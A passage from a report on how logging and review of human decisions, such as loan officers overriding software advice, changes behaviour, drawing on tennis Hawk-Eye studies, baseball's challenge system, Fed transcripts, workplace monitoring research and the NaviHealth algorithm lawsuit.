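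We can't tell from the election study which judges give way under scrutiny. Only 17 of the judges faced re-election, so if a tenth of them were good at overriding the machine, that would be about two people. A bank would also have trouble using a log to find employees like Anna, because banks and courts both see the results of only some decisions.

### Tennis officials and Hawk-Eye

Tennis avoids this difficulty, because cameras record where every ball landed, whatever the officials decided. Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras to reconstruct the ball's path, with an average error of 3.6 mm. From March 2006, players at some professional tournaments could challenge a call, and a large screen then showed the result to the whole stadium. Each player had two or three challenges per set and kept a challenge if it succeeded. Line judges make their calls before they see Hawk-Eye's result, so they can't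 defer to it, but they know it may contradict them in public.

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 men's tennis matches from before players could challenge calls with 589 from afterwards. They could judge both sets of calls by the same standard because Hawk-Eye had already recorded the ball in the earlier matches. When a challenge had overturned a call, they worked out what the official had originally called.

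| Where the ball landed | Mistake | Change once players could challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 mm outside the line | Calling it in | 8.6 points more often |
| Up to 20 mm inside the line | Calling it out | 4.1 points less often |
| 20 to 40 mm inside the line | Calling it out | 7.7 points less often |
| Within 100 mm on either side | Either | 1.1 points less often |

The first change was large, since officials had previously made that mistake on about a quarter of such balls. On average, they became more willing to call a close ball in, so they exchanged one kind of mistake for another. The small fall in total mistakes could be due to chance. The latest analysis doesn't support the clear improvement described in some accounts of an earlier version of the study.

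The shift is reasonably well established (p = 0.034 for the difference between the two sides of the line). But when the comparison covers only events held both with and without challenges, the shift is about a third smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.152).

Almog and colleagues think officials wanted to avoid having "out" calls reversed, because those reversals cause more trouble. If an official wrongly calls a ball in during a rally and Hawk-Eye shows that it was out, the challenger wins the point. A wrong "out" call stops play, so if Hawk-Eye shows that the ball was in, the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too.

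Officials moved towards wrong "in" calls, even though challenges corrected 33.8% of those and only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls. Fear of being caught would have pushed them the other way, so the shift fits the idea that they cared about what happened after a reversal. A loan officer might likewise worry less about how often her manager reviews a kind of decision than about how unpleasant the review is.

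Officials may also have taken more care. In rallies, where the ball travels at about 83 km/h, mistakes on balls within 100 mm of the line fell by 2.3 points, though the evidence for this is fairly weak. On serves, which average 150 km/h, total mistakes didn't change, but mistakes on balls within 20 mm of the line rose by 7.3 points. Paying more attention probably helps officials judge a slow ball, but if they can't see a serve any better, they can only change which way they guess.

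These changes would also mislead an organisation that predicted the value of review from its old decisions. Before players could challenge, officials made 13.9 mistakes per 100 calls on balls landing within 100 mm of the line. If officials had kept calling the same way, correcting the proportion of mistakes that challenges did would have left 10.2. Only 9.0 remained, because officials had changed how they made calls, but a larger share of these were wrong "in" calls. If a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call, the prediction would overstate the benefit. A bank could make the same error if it estimated the value of a log by auditing last year's loans.

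### Baseball's new challenge system

In baseball, when the batter doesn't swing, the home-plate umpire calls a pitch a strike if it passes through the strike zone, an area above the plate, and a ball if it doesn't. Cameras had monitored these calls for years before anyone could appeal to them. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of one monitoring system, QuesTec. That study found some evidence that umpires shirked less under monitoring, but stressed that they already responded to the league's directives. Another study the paper cites found that umpires became more precise over the years while their biases persisted.

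In 2026, Major League Baseball let batters, pitchers and catchers challenge umpires' calls. They must appeal immediately, and the camera system's ruling appears in the stadium and is final. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. According to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, players made 10,557 challenges during the season, and 5,686 of them succeeded.

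Lee and colleagues analysed more than four million calls from 2015 to August 2026. They separately measured where umpires switch from calling balls to calling strikes and how sharply they switch. The first is like Anna's threshold, and the second reflects how well an umpire can tell the two kinds of pitch apart. In 2026, the boundary moved further towards the cameras' strike zone than expected from the trend in earlier years. Its sharpness stayed on trend, so umpires apparently changed their standard without improving more than usual at seeing the ball.

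The change shows up in the kinds of mistakes umpires made on pitches within three inches of the edge.

| Type of pitch | Umpire's mistake | 2015–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastball (four-seam) | Strike call on a pitch outside the zone | 41.9% | 25.0% |
| Fastball (four-seam) | Ball call on a pitch inside the zone | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Changeup (a slower pitch) | Strike call on a pitch outside the zone | 40.8% | 20.2% |
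| Changeup (a slower pitch) | Ball call on a pitch inside the zone | 13.3% | 18.1% |

Some of this large apparent improvement may come from a change in the definition of the strike zone. Lee and colleagues measured all the seasons against the 2026 zone, which the league introduced in the same year as the challenges, so some of the earlier "mistakes" were calls that followed older practice. They adjust for the new definition when they estimate where the boundary lies, but they warn that they can't fully separate its effect from that of challenges. Every umpire also came under the new system at once, so there is no group to compare them with.

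Individual corrections had a brief effect. After the cameras changed a call from ball to strike, umpires called more strikes near that edge of the zone for the rest of the game (p = 0.014), compared with games in which the cameras had upheld a similar call. After the opposite correction, they called fewer strikes there, but that shift could be due to chance. Neither shift was detectable by the start of the umpire's next game, although small effects could have persisted. The lasting change over the season therefore probably didn't come from umpires remembering particular embarrassments. They may have learned the new zone in advance or called every pitch with a possible challenge in mind.

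Before 2026, umpires favoured batters with several All-Star selections by giving them a smaller strike zone than other batters. The difference narrowed considerably in 2026, but umpires still called more strikes when a batter had three balls and no strikes than when he had two strikes and no balls. Making calls reviewable may have made umpires less generous to famous players, though the new strike zone could also have contributed. If so, a log could similarly restrain a loan officer who favours well-known customers.

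Players decide which calls the cameras review, and Lee and colleagues found that players left many wrong calls unchallenged. An umpire therefore gets feedback on an unrepresentative sample of his mistakes. Loan officers whose managers read only their overrides get similarly unrepresentative feedback.

### Competing motives

Umpires' decisions changed, but nobody has shown why. Three weeks into the season, CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reported that Dodgers manager Dave Roberts thought umpires "bear down" because no one wants to be embarrassed, though he was guessing at their motives. If greater concentration had been the main effect, we would also expect the umpires' boundary to have become sharper than the trend predicted, and it didn't.

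Almog and colleagues list several possible motives in tennis and say they can't separate them. A leading official told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in, which makes instructions a less likely explanation. Officials might have felt ashamed of public reversals or wanted to avoid arguments over replays. They might also have learned from Hawk-Eye to correct for errors in their own vision, since research suggests that people tend to misjudge where a bouncing ball lands. Officials judged 42.8% of balls within 20 mm of the line to be in before players could challenge and 49.0% afterward, which is consistent with such learning.

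Officials also changed their calls during a match. After a challenge turned an "out" call into "in", they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call later close balls in than after a challenge that upheld an "out" call. Either shame or learning could explain this. Television replays had exposed mistakes before 2006, but the challenge system made the exposure immediate, visible to the crowd and consequential all at once.

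To separate these motives, a league could show some rulings only to the official after the match and others to the whole stadium. Private rulings would be enough if officials were mainly learning, but would have much less effect if they mainly feared embarrassment. The league could also simplify the rule for replaying points and see whether officials stopped favouring "in". A bank could fairly easily run the first test on its loan officers by sending audits of their decisions to the officers alone in some branches and to their managers as well in others.

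## Central bankers before and after their debates went on record

In 1993, members of the committee that sets US interest rates learned that their words were on record and that the public would be able to read them after five years. Umpires, by contrast, know that video may show they were wrong within seconds. The committee had no machine advising it, but its case is the best-known natural experiment on whether people disagree less when someone may later read what they said.

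### Transcripts in a drawer

The Federal Open Market Committee sets the main interest rate of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. The Fed's seven governors and 12 regional bank presidents all join the committee's discussions, though only 12 of the 19 can vote at any one time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but only after typing up nearly every word in transcripts, which they kept.

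In 1975 the Fed's chairman told a congressman that he could not supply transcripts because staff routinely disposed of them, according to Federal Reserve History's *Transparency*. Staff apparently began collecting them soon afterwards. Notes on the Crises (2026) reports that the Fed worried that a lawsuit or a new rule would require it to produce detailed records. Nobody was willing to destroy the transcripts, so a senior official kept putting them in a drawer.

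The Fed's old transcripts came to light in October 1993, when Henry Gonzalez, who chaired the House Banking Committee, was pressing the Fed to be more open. Most members learned of them during a conference call on 15 October. Gonzalez wanted the Fed to release transcripts 60 days after each meeting, as American Banker's *Greenspan Has Himself to Blame for Fervid Interest in Transcripts* reported, while Alan Greenspan, the chairman, offered edited versions after five years. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years. It formally extended the policy to new meetings only in February 1995, but members had good reason to expect this from the start.

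Greenspan had told Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers can rarely test such a warning because private discussions usually go unrecorded, but here they have transcripts from both periods. Until October 1993 most members believed that outsiders would never read their words, and from November they assumed that outsiders would. The change came from political pressure and surprised most members, so it wasn't a response to how the meetings were going.

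Staff made transcripts in both periods, so the difference was what members knew about them. A bank would run a similar experiment if it told its loan officers that the software had always stored their overrides and that auditors would soon read them.

### Why the votes don't answer the question

The committee also votes, but there are few dissenting votes to compare before and after 1993. University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes research showing that the chair's preferred rate change passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have little effect. A member who has lost the argument therefore gains little by voting against the chair.

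Meade (2005) read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to find out what members really wanted. She classified 1,205 statements of preference by whether the member agreed with Greenspan's proposal, wanted a lower rate or wanted a higher one. Members disagreed aloud much more often than they voted against him. She points to a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 9% in official decisions and 40% in the justices' private votes.

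### Less disagreement aloud

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used records of what members said to test whether the prospect of publication made them more reluctant to disagree. They modelled members who care about their careers and compared their incentives to dissent in public and in private. After 1993, members were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan. An earlier version, Meade and Stasavage (2004), reports this for both the current interest rate and the "bias", the committee's view of where rates might go next.

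Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, object that the drop was small and that members had seldom disagreed with Greenspan even before it. The study they criticize compared only three years on each side of the change, and moderates joined the committee during that time. Greenspan may also have started to work harder for agreement. These objections are serious because the whole committee learned about the transcripts at about the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

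### Newer and more experienced members

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, dealt with this problem by comparing members with each other. Outsiders know little about a newcomer's ability, so each remark should affect her reputation more than it would affect the reputation of someone with 20 years at the Fed. If members respond to publication because they worry about their reputations, newcomers should change more. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all members equally, such as a recession or a new style of meeting.

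Hansen and colleagues expected publication to have two effects. Members might prepare better, knowing that future readers would judge their grasp of the economy. They might also conform, as in Prat's earlier model, in which an employee says what a skilled person would be expected to say. Hansen and colleagues looked for these effects in different parts of the meeting. In the first part, members described the state of the economy after weeks of gathering information, and Greenspan usually said little. In the second, he proposed a policy and the others responded.

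The researchers followed the 19 members serving in October 1993, using meetings from four years before that month to four years after. To measure preparation, they counted the numbers each member mentioned and calculated the share of time spent discussing data. To see whether a member raised the same topics as everyone else, they used a program that sorts words into 40 topics, such as inflation or trade, according to which words tend to occur together. They also used Meade's notes to learn which topics members discussed when they disagreed with Greenspan, and from this estimated the probability that each member agreed with him at each meeting.

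The table shows how much more or less a newcomer changed after October 1993 than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. The differences are percentages of the average before then.

| Part of the meeting | Measure | Newcomer's extra change |
|---|---|---|
| State of the economy | Numbers mentioned | +48% |
| State of the economy | Share of time on data | +24% |
| State of the economy | Similarity to colleagues' topics | −1% to −7% |
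| Policy | Separate statements | −34% |
| Policy | Questions asked | −52% |
| Policy | Numbers mentioned | +78% |
| Policy | Estimated probability of agreeing with Greenspan | +3.5% |

After publication, newcomers brought more data and a wider range of topics to the first part of the meeting. In the second part, they spoke less often, asked fewer questions and stuck to fewer topics. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publication led newcomers to prepare more and conform more.

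The evidence for conformity is weaker than the evidence for less back-and-forth. The 3.5% increase is only about three percentage points, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers sorted words into 70 topics instead of 40. When they used Meade and Stasavage's record of disagreement, newcomers seemed to disagree less than veterans, but the difference was not significant. Among all 19 members, the estimated probability of agreeing with Greenspan hardly changed.

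Hansen and colleagues also ran the analysis as if the transcripts had come to light in October 1990. Since nothing happened then, newcomers and veterans should not have diverged. Only one measure, the number of words in the policy discussion, showed a significant difference. But newcomers' use of numbers in the first part rose by an estimated 47.5% relative to veterans', almost exactly the increase after the real event. The researchers attributed this to noise because the estimate was very imprecise. Even so, it makes the 48% in the table poor evidence of better preparation. The other measures hold up better, because in this test newcomers spent relatively less time on data and used fewer numbers when discussing policy, the opposite of what happened after 1993.

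### Whether preparation outweighed conformity

A member who prepares better has more to tell her colleagues, but one who conforms tells them less than she knows. To judge the net effect, Hansen and colleagues measured influence with a method similar to Google's for ranking web pages. A member scores highly if her colleagues, especially influential ones, later discuss the topics she raised.

Newcomers gained influence relative to veterans after 1993. Their influence on the committee within a meeting rose by about 2% to 7%, and their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by about 2% to 12%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity between topics. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity.

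Some of the second increase could be due to conformity. If a newcomer repeats the committee's usual topics in one policy discussion, and the committee returns to them at the next meeting, she will appear to have influenced it. This is less of a problem for the first measure, which compares what members said about the economy with what the committee said later about policy, because newcomers had moved away from their colleagues' topics when discussing the economy. But the evidence that newcomers influenced Greenspan within a meeting is weak.

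A member can also get others to discuss a topic without persuading them. Greenspan might have talked about housing because a newcomer had mentioned it, and still rejected her view. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that their finding doesn't show that interest-rate decisions improved.

### Other changes around 1993

On 4 February 1994, the Fed publicly announced a change in policy for the first time (The Texas Observer, 1994). After that, members might have argued less because they expected financial markets to react to signs of a divided committee. Comparing newcomers with veterans rules out this explanation only if both groups cared equally about appearing united, and newcomers might well have cared more.

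The transcripts also changed. From 1994, staff lightly edited speakers' words to make them easier to read. If they removed brief interjections, members would seem to interrupt each other less even if they hadn't changed their behavior. Editing could therefore explain some of the drop in the simple comparison for all 19 members, which showed 16% fewer statements and 29% fewer questions in the policy discussion. It is less likely to explain why newcomers changed more than veterans, unless editors treated the two groups differently.

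Some members may also have become more careful before October 1993, which would make the studies understate the effect. Ten months earlier, Greenspan (1992) had replied to Gonzalez's proposal for a literal public record, and four members learned about the transcripts before the others did. When Hansen and colleagues left out those four, most of their estimates grew.

Gardner and Woolley studied a longer period, covering every meeting from 1978 to 2007. The share of sentences with words typical of reasoning about a policy's merits rose from 14.3% before the change to 18.6% after it, but the rise had begun when Greenspan became chairman in 1987. After accounting for who was chairman, the economy and other factors, they found no significant effect of publication on reasoning, and only a temporary drop in informal language. Their finding doesn't contradict Meade and Stasavage's, because a member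 who has decided not to challenge Greenspan can still give well-argued reasons for agreeing with him.

### Debate that moves elsewhere

Members who worry about the transcript can also voice their disagreements before the meeting starts. The transcript would then show more agreement, although the committee would be as divided as before. Hansen and colleagues quote former governor Laurence Meyer, who recalled that Greenspan would visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning.

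The committee's rules discourage all its members from meeting privately but don't prevent such visits. The regional presidents worked in other cities and had less opportunity for them. The main results became stronger when the researchers left out the governors, so Greenspan's visits to governors can't explain them. Presidents could still have phoned each other, and the transcripts wouldn't include those calls.

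The Bank of England chose to leave some of its debate unrecorded. Its rate-setting committee debates freely on the first day of a meeting, and members read prepared statements on the second. Since 2015 its policy has been to publish transcripts of only the second day, eight years after the meeting. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Fed, recommended this in a 2014 review. In *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, an interview with Hays, Meade speculated that he might propose something similar at the Fed. She agreed that Fed policymakers spoke longer and interrupted less once the Fed published transcripts, but doubted that this meant they had stopped debating. She recalled that they would continue discussions over coffee.

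A bank could follow the same principle by logging an officer's decision and reasons but not the conversation in which she asked a colleague for advice. She could then raise an objection she was unsure about without having to defend it later. The safety team would lose some useful information, because it would never hear the objections she dropped.

### What carries over to loan officers

Committee members, like loan officers, leave a lasting record that could affect their careers, and they don't know who will read it. If loan officers respond as committee members did, a log will change newer officers' behavior most. Hansen and colleagues cite a study that fits this, in which inexperienced stock analysts strayed less from the consensus forecast than experienced ones.

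Greenspan's proposal also worked much like a software recommendation. Newcomers contributed more before hearing it and held back more after hearing it, much as Tetlock's theory predicts for people who know their audience's views. But Greenspan was a respected chairman whose good opinion mattered to them. Software has no such standing unless officers believe its recommendations reflect what the bank wants.

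A bank officer may have more to fear from the record than a committee member. The public can read a member's words only after five years, when she may have left the Fed, while an officer's manager can read the log the next morning. The 60-day delay Gonzalez proposed would have been closer to the bank's situation, but the Fed never tried it. However, most entries in a bank's log will interest nobody, whereas committee members are public figures whose remarks journalists and historians will study.

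Silence is also less likely to change the outcome in a committee. If a newcomer keeps an objection to herself, another member may raise it, and Greenspan would probably have got his way anyway. But if Anna keeps quiet about a bad recommendation, the bank acts on it, often without anyone else having read the file.

The transcripts also let members show that they had prepared, by citing figures and raising topics that others had missed. Anna could not show this in a log that stores only "accept" or "override". She would face the same pressure to agree as the newcomers did, but she would not have their reason to prepare.

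## Stress, autonomy and changed behavior among monitored professionals

The Fed's committee meets only a few days a year, but a log can cover every decision a loan officer makes. Logging could therefore affect more than her individual decisions, for example by making her job more stressful or giving her reasons to work around the system. Researchers have mostly studied such effects in other kinds of electronic performance monitoring, the use of technology to observe, record and analyse how employees work. Employers use it to measure typing speed, track nurses' locations and film police officers' dealings with the public.

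### Average effects on stress, satisfaction and performance

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combines the results of 63 studies covering 70 separate groups of people. It reports the link between monitoring and each outcome as a correlation, where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 means a perfect link.

| Outcome | Groups studied | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
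|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behavior | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Monitoring correlates positively with counterproductive behavior, even though employers often monitor staff to catch it. Such behavior includes working less than agreed, wasting the employer's resources and humiliating colleagues. Siegel and colleagues suggest that workers who see monitoring as a sign of distrust may want to retaliate.

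A correlation of 0.11 is small. In a company that monitored half its staff, it would mean that the average monitored worker was more stressed than about 59% of unmonitored workers, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference.

Ravid, White and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, analysed 94 groups with 23,461 people. They also found more stress among monitored workers and no evidence of better performance. The two teams probably drew on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

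Monitoring's links to stress and performance vary widely between workplaces. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and stress has a standard deviation of 0.18 across settings. If the correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring is associated with less stress in about a quarter of settings. For performance the standard deviation is 0.10, so monitored staff probably do better work at some employers and worse work at others.

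### What employers do with the data

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an early version with fewer studies, found that staff had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively. Employers monitor openly when they tell staff what data they collect and why. They can make monitoring less invasive by limiting who sees the data, reporting on groups instead of individuals or giving staff some control over when they are monitored. A bank could do most of this with a decision log, for example by showing managers override rates by branch instead of by officer.

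The purpose of monitoring may also matter. In the 2020 analysis, attitudes were worse when employers monitored staff to judge their performance (a correlation of −0.20) and better when they did it to help staff develop (0.20). But only three groups were in the second category, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect or a negative one. Stress rose by similar amounts under every purpose tested, but no study of monitoring for development had measured stress, so the analysis can't show whether a log used only for training would be stressful.

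Siegel and colleagues found that feedback made a larger difference. Where the monitoring system gave workers feedback, monitoring's correlation was 0.27 with stress and −0.31 with job satisfaction. Without feedback, the correlations were −0.02 and −0.10, neither clearly different from zero. This is surprising, since people often want to know how they are doing. Employers that build feedback into their monitoring may also be the ones that press staff hardest, so the feedback itself might not be the cause. A bank should still be careful about showing an officer her override rate every morning.

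Performance targets were associated with lower job satisfaction (−0.25, compared with −0.08 without targets) but not with better performance. Siegel and colleagues mention an exception among professionals, an experiment in which airline captains cut their fuel use most when they had a specific target. Captains control much of their fuel use and can measure it on every flight, whereas a loan officer can't know how many overrides would be right in a given month.

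Frequent monitoring can also go with better work. In the first of two field studies in *The Invisible Eye*, employees did better on measures of call quality when less time passed between assessments. Many decision logs, however, record everything but assess very little. An officer might bear the stress of constant recording without the benefit of regular discussions about her work.

### How far these findings apply to expert judgment

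Field researchers have mostly studied monitoring in call centers, where the work is highly standardised. A supervisor who listens to a call can hear whether the agent followed the script, but a manager can't tell from an officer's override of AI advice whether the officer was right. Unlike call center agents, officers also have to worry that a reviewer could ask why they rejected advice that turned out to be good or accepted advice that turned out to be bad.

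The evidence on stress and satisfaction comes almost entirely from workers' self-reports. Some researchers also relied on workers to report how much they were monitored. An unhappy employee might notice the monitoring more and rate her stress higher, which would produce a correlation even if monitoring had no effect on stress. Researchers measured performance more objectively, often by speed or number of errors.

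Laboratory studies found no link between monitoring and stress, while field studies found a correlation of 0.16. Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably underestimate the harm because they are short and don't affect anyone's job. In one, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. But the field studies could also overestimate the harm. Only three were experiments, and the others mostly compared workers or workplaces that already differed. Call centers, for example, monitor their staff closely and may be stressful for other reasons, such as angry customers. The effect of a log on loan officers' stress could be anywhere from nothing to more than the average.

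### When software does the watching

In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) tested whether people object more to being monitored by a machine than by a person. Autonomy means feeling free to choose how to act. In two of their four experiments, groups of students on video calls thought up ideas for a theme park. The researchers told them that either an AI or a research assistant was monitoring and evaluating their work, but the AI was just a Zoom account named "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group received a message that it wasn't coming up with enough ideas. The students then had five minutes to invent attractions on their own.

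In the first of these experiments, students who thought an AI was watching invented 6.1 attractions on average, compared with 8.4 for the others. About 31% of them criticised the surveillance afterwards, compared with 7% of the others. However, the research assistant had delivered the message aloud, while the AI's was in writing. When Schlund and Zitek made the two versions nearly identical, the gap narrowed to 6.2 attractions compared with 7.7. Students under the AI also felt less autonomous, which seemed to explain why they criticised the surveillance more, but not why they had fewer ideas.

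Neither experiment included unobserved students, so the results don't show whether the research assistant's presence did any harm. Every student also received a reprimand, and logging without reprimands might bother people less.

In their largest experiment, Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine selling products by phone. Software or a person would analyse a sample of their calls, either to evaluate them or to give them feedback for their own development. The table shows the average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

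| Purpose and watcher | Felt autonomy | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by software | 2.49 | 5.20 |
| Evaluation by a person | 2.85 | 4.92 |
| Development, feedback from software | 3.18 | 4.34 |
| Development, feedback from a person | 3.03 | 4.55 |

The purpose of monitoring affected how autonomous people felt more than whether software or a person did the monitoring. People evaluated by software felt less autonomous than people evaluated by a person, but using the software for development instead of evaluation increased their sense of autonomy by twice that difference. When the purpose was development, there was no clear difference between monitoring by software and monitoring by a person.

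Raveendhran and Fast (2021) had argued the opposite, that people find tracking less unpleasant if they believe no human is looking. Schlund and Zitek think this holds when tracking is meant to help people develop, because software can inform them without judging them. A bank could apply both findings by letting an officer see an analysis of her own decisions that her manager can't open. If the bank instead let software score officers for their managers, it would come closer to the condition people liked least. Officers might resent this even more if the score came from the software they had disagreed with, although Schlund and Zitek didn't test that.

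The participants were students or online volunteers imagining a job, so they had little at stake, and their stated intention to quit is weak evidence that real employees would resign. The difference in intention to quit between software and human evaluation could also be due to chance (p = 0.072).

### Factory workers who hid better methods

*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) reports that workers in a Chinese phone factory responded to observation by hiding their best working methods. Managers could see across the whole factory floor, and a whiteboard at each line showed its hourly output. Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary workers, and only three senior managers knew who they were.

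Colleagues quickly taught the students faster ways to do their tasks, but told them not to use these methods when a manager or customer came near. One student said that one method made attaching bar codes at least four times faster. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, and output fell when managers were watching because the official method was slower.

The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they had no financial reason to work faster or to hide their tricks from management. They hid the tricks because explaining them was too much trouble. An experienced line worker who had moved into training said that workers found useful improvements, but "we don't have the kind of data they want". *The Transparency Trap* (Harvard Business Review, 2014), Bernstein's later article for managers, adds that people sometimes stop experimenting when they feel exposed. Loan officers who have to write a reason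 for each override may face the same problem.

Bernstein then tested whether privacy would help. A worker had remarked that her line would be more productive behind a curtain, so he had the factory hang curtains around two randomly chosen lines for five months. He compared their day and night shifts with those on 14 other lines.

| Defect-free units per hour | Before the curtains | After the curtains |
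|---|---|---|
| Lines with curtains | 216.0 | 240.0 |
| Other lines | 219.1 | 218.2 |

Output rose by about 25 units an hour (about 11%) more on the lines with curtains than on the other lines. When Bernstein controlled for lasting differences between lines, the gain was about 15 to 17 units. The night shift also improved, even though its workers thought the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, so feeling special doesn't explain their gain. But only two lines had curtains, and something else about those lines could have contributed.

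Workers behind the curtains swapped tasks to clear bottlenecks and tried out ideas before showing them to management. Engineers could still follow each line's output on their computers, and colleagues on the same line could see each other, so the curtains hid only the workers' methods from outsiders. A bank could do something similar by reviewing the results of officers' decisions without recording each step. Officers would then be free to find methods that work for them, like the forecasters who were held accountable only for accuracy.

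But hidden shortcuts are safer where someone can soon check the result. A factory finds out within the hour whether a phone works, and the workers who took shortcuts made defect-free phones. If Anna secretly skips a document check to save time, the bank may not discover the mistake for years, and it could harm an applicant.

### How a log can change what it measures

Reactivity is a change in behavior caused by being observed or measured. One of Bernstein's students saw it on the whiteboard where her production line recorded its hourly output. The figure was always 240 units, exactly the target, and the worker who wrote it down never seemed to check the actual count, so managers learned nothing from the record.

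An officer could do something similar with time stamps. Suppose a bank questions any decision that takes less than a minute. Boris knows that 15 of his 40 daily applications are simple enough to decide in 20 seconds. If he leaves each of those open for another 40 seconds, he wastes ten minutes a day, and the log makes it look as if he never rushes. A reviewer might notice that his decisions bunch together just after the one-minute mark, but that could also mean he is using the full minute to consider each application because the bank asked him to.

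When people must log a reason, their safest choice is one that nobody follows up. This may be why staff at the two Saudi hospitals so often chose "physician approved override", though some of those approvals may well have happened. If officers find that "additional documents received" never leads to questions, they could use it for every objection. The safety team would then think that missing documents were the software's main weakness.

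Staff can also avoid creating a record. If the log starts when an officer opens the software's recommendation, she might decide easy cases without opening it. She could also phone an applicant and suggest that he withdraw and reapply for a smaller amount. The log would then list the application as withdrawn by the applicant, although she had in effect made a decision.

A bank could make its log harder to game by not telling officers which patterns it looks for. The researchers who scored forecasters on their process didn't tell them which activities counted. But employees tend to have better attitudes towards monitoring when employers are open about it, so the bank could lose some goodwill by being secretive. The bank would probably do better to count less and have someone discuss a few cases with each officer, since a conversation about the file is harder to fake than a time stamp.

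### Staff held to an algorithm's prediction at a UnitedHealth subsidiary

Some managers do more than record disagreement. Reporters at STAT, a health news outlet, found that NaviHealth had set its staff a target for staying close to an algorithm's predictions. NaviHealth, a US company that managed rehabilitation care for insurers, belonged to UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer. The algorithm, nH Predict, predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with a database of about six million others (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

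In 2022, NaviHealth told its case managers to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the algorithm's projections, and in 2023 it narrowed this to 1%, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. STAT took the figures from internal documents. If the target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, a manager with 30 patients projected to stay 20 days each could approve 18 extra days in total at 3% and 6 at 1%. Under the 1% target, one patient who needed another week would put her over the limit unless others went home early.

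STAT's summary of its series for the Online Journalism Awards describes employees who felt the technology was taking over their medical judgment and who faced dismissal if they didn't follow its predictions closely. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2024) reports that when employees argued for a longer stay, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. Case managers therefore had good reason to think that disagreeing was risky and pointless.

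UnitedHealth denies using the tool to make coverage decisions. It told STAT reporters Ross and Herman that the tool serves only as a guide to the kind of help a patient might need, and told Healthcare Dive that it bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. These statements don't rule out the reported pressure on case managers. A company can formally apply Medicare's criteria while a staff target influences how hard a case manager argues that a patient meets them.

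The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. According to Potter, Lokken's insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The lawsuit alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, but that those who did won about 90% of the time.

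The 90% figure is the share of appeals that patients won, though many people have repeated it as the algorithm's error rate. By the lawsuit's numbers, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980. The share of wrong denials among those could be much lower if patients with the strongest cases are the most likely to appeal, or nearly as high if very ill patients often lack the strength to appeal.

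Potter reports that by late September 2026 the lawsuit had survived a major challenge and the company had had to hand over internal information. Surviving the challenge does not mean the court found the claims true. According to the American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No*, the plaintiffs have since amended their complaint to focus more on the lack of human oversight and less on the algorithm.

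The targets are the best-supported claim, because STAT obtained the documents that contain them. The evidence for the threat of dismissal is largely what current and former employees told reporters, and people with strong objections are more likely to contact a journalist. The claims about appeals come from the family's lawyers, though Potter also cites federal investigators who found that insurers reversed 97% of the appealed denials that NaviHealth had processed. None of this evidence shows how many patients went home too early because a case manager was worried about her target.

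The case also isn't evidence about the effect of logging alone, because NaviHealth combined measurement with a numerical target and, by the employees' accounts, a threat of dismissal, and because shorter stays saved insurers money. A bank that only stored its officers' overrides would put far less pressure on them.

The targets could also have made the algorithm look better than it was. Suppose it predicted 20 days for patients who needed 25 on average, and case managers kept the stays to within 1% of the prediction. Anyone who later compared predicted stays with actual ones would find the algorithm almost perfectly accurate. If the company added those stays to the database, the algorithm would learn that such patients need 20 days.

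## Reviewing logged disagreements without punishing people

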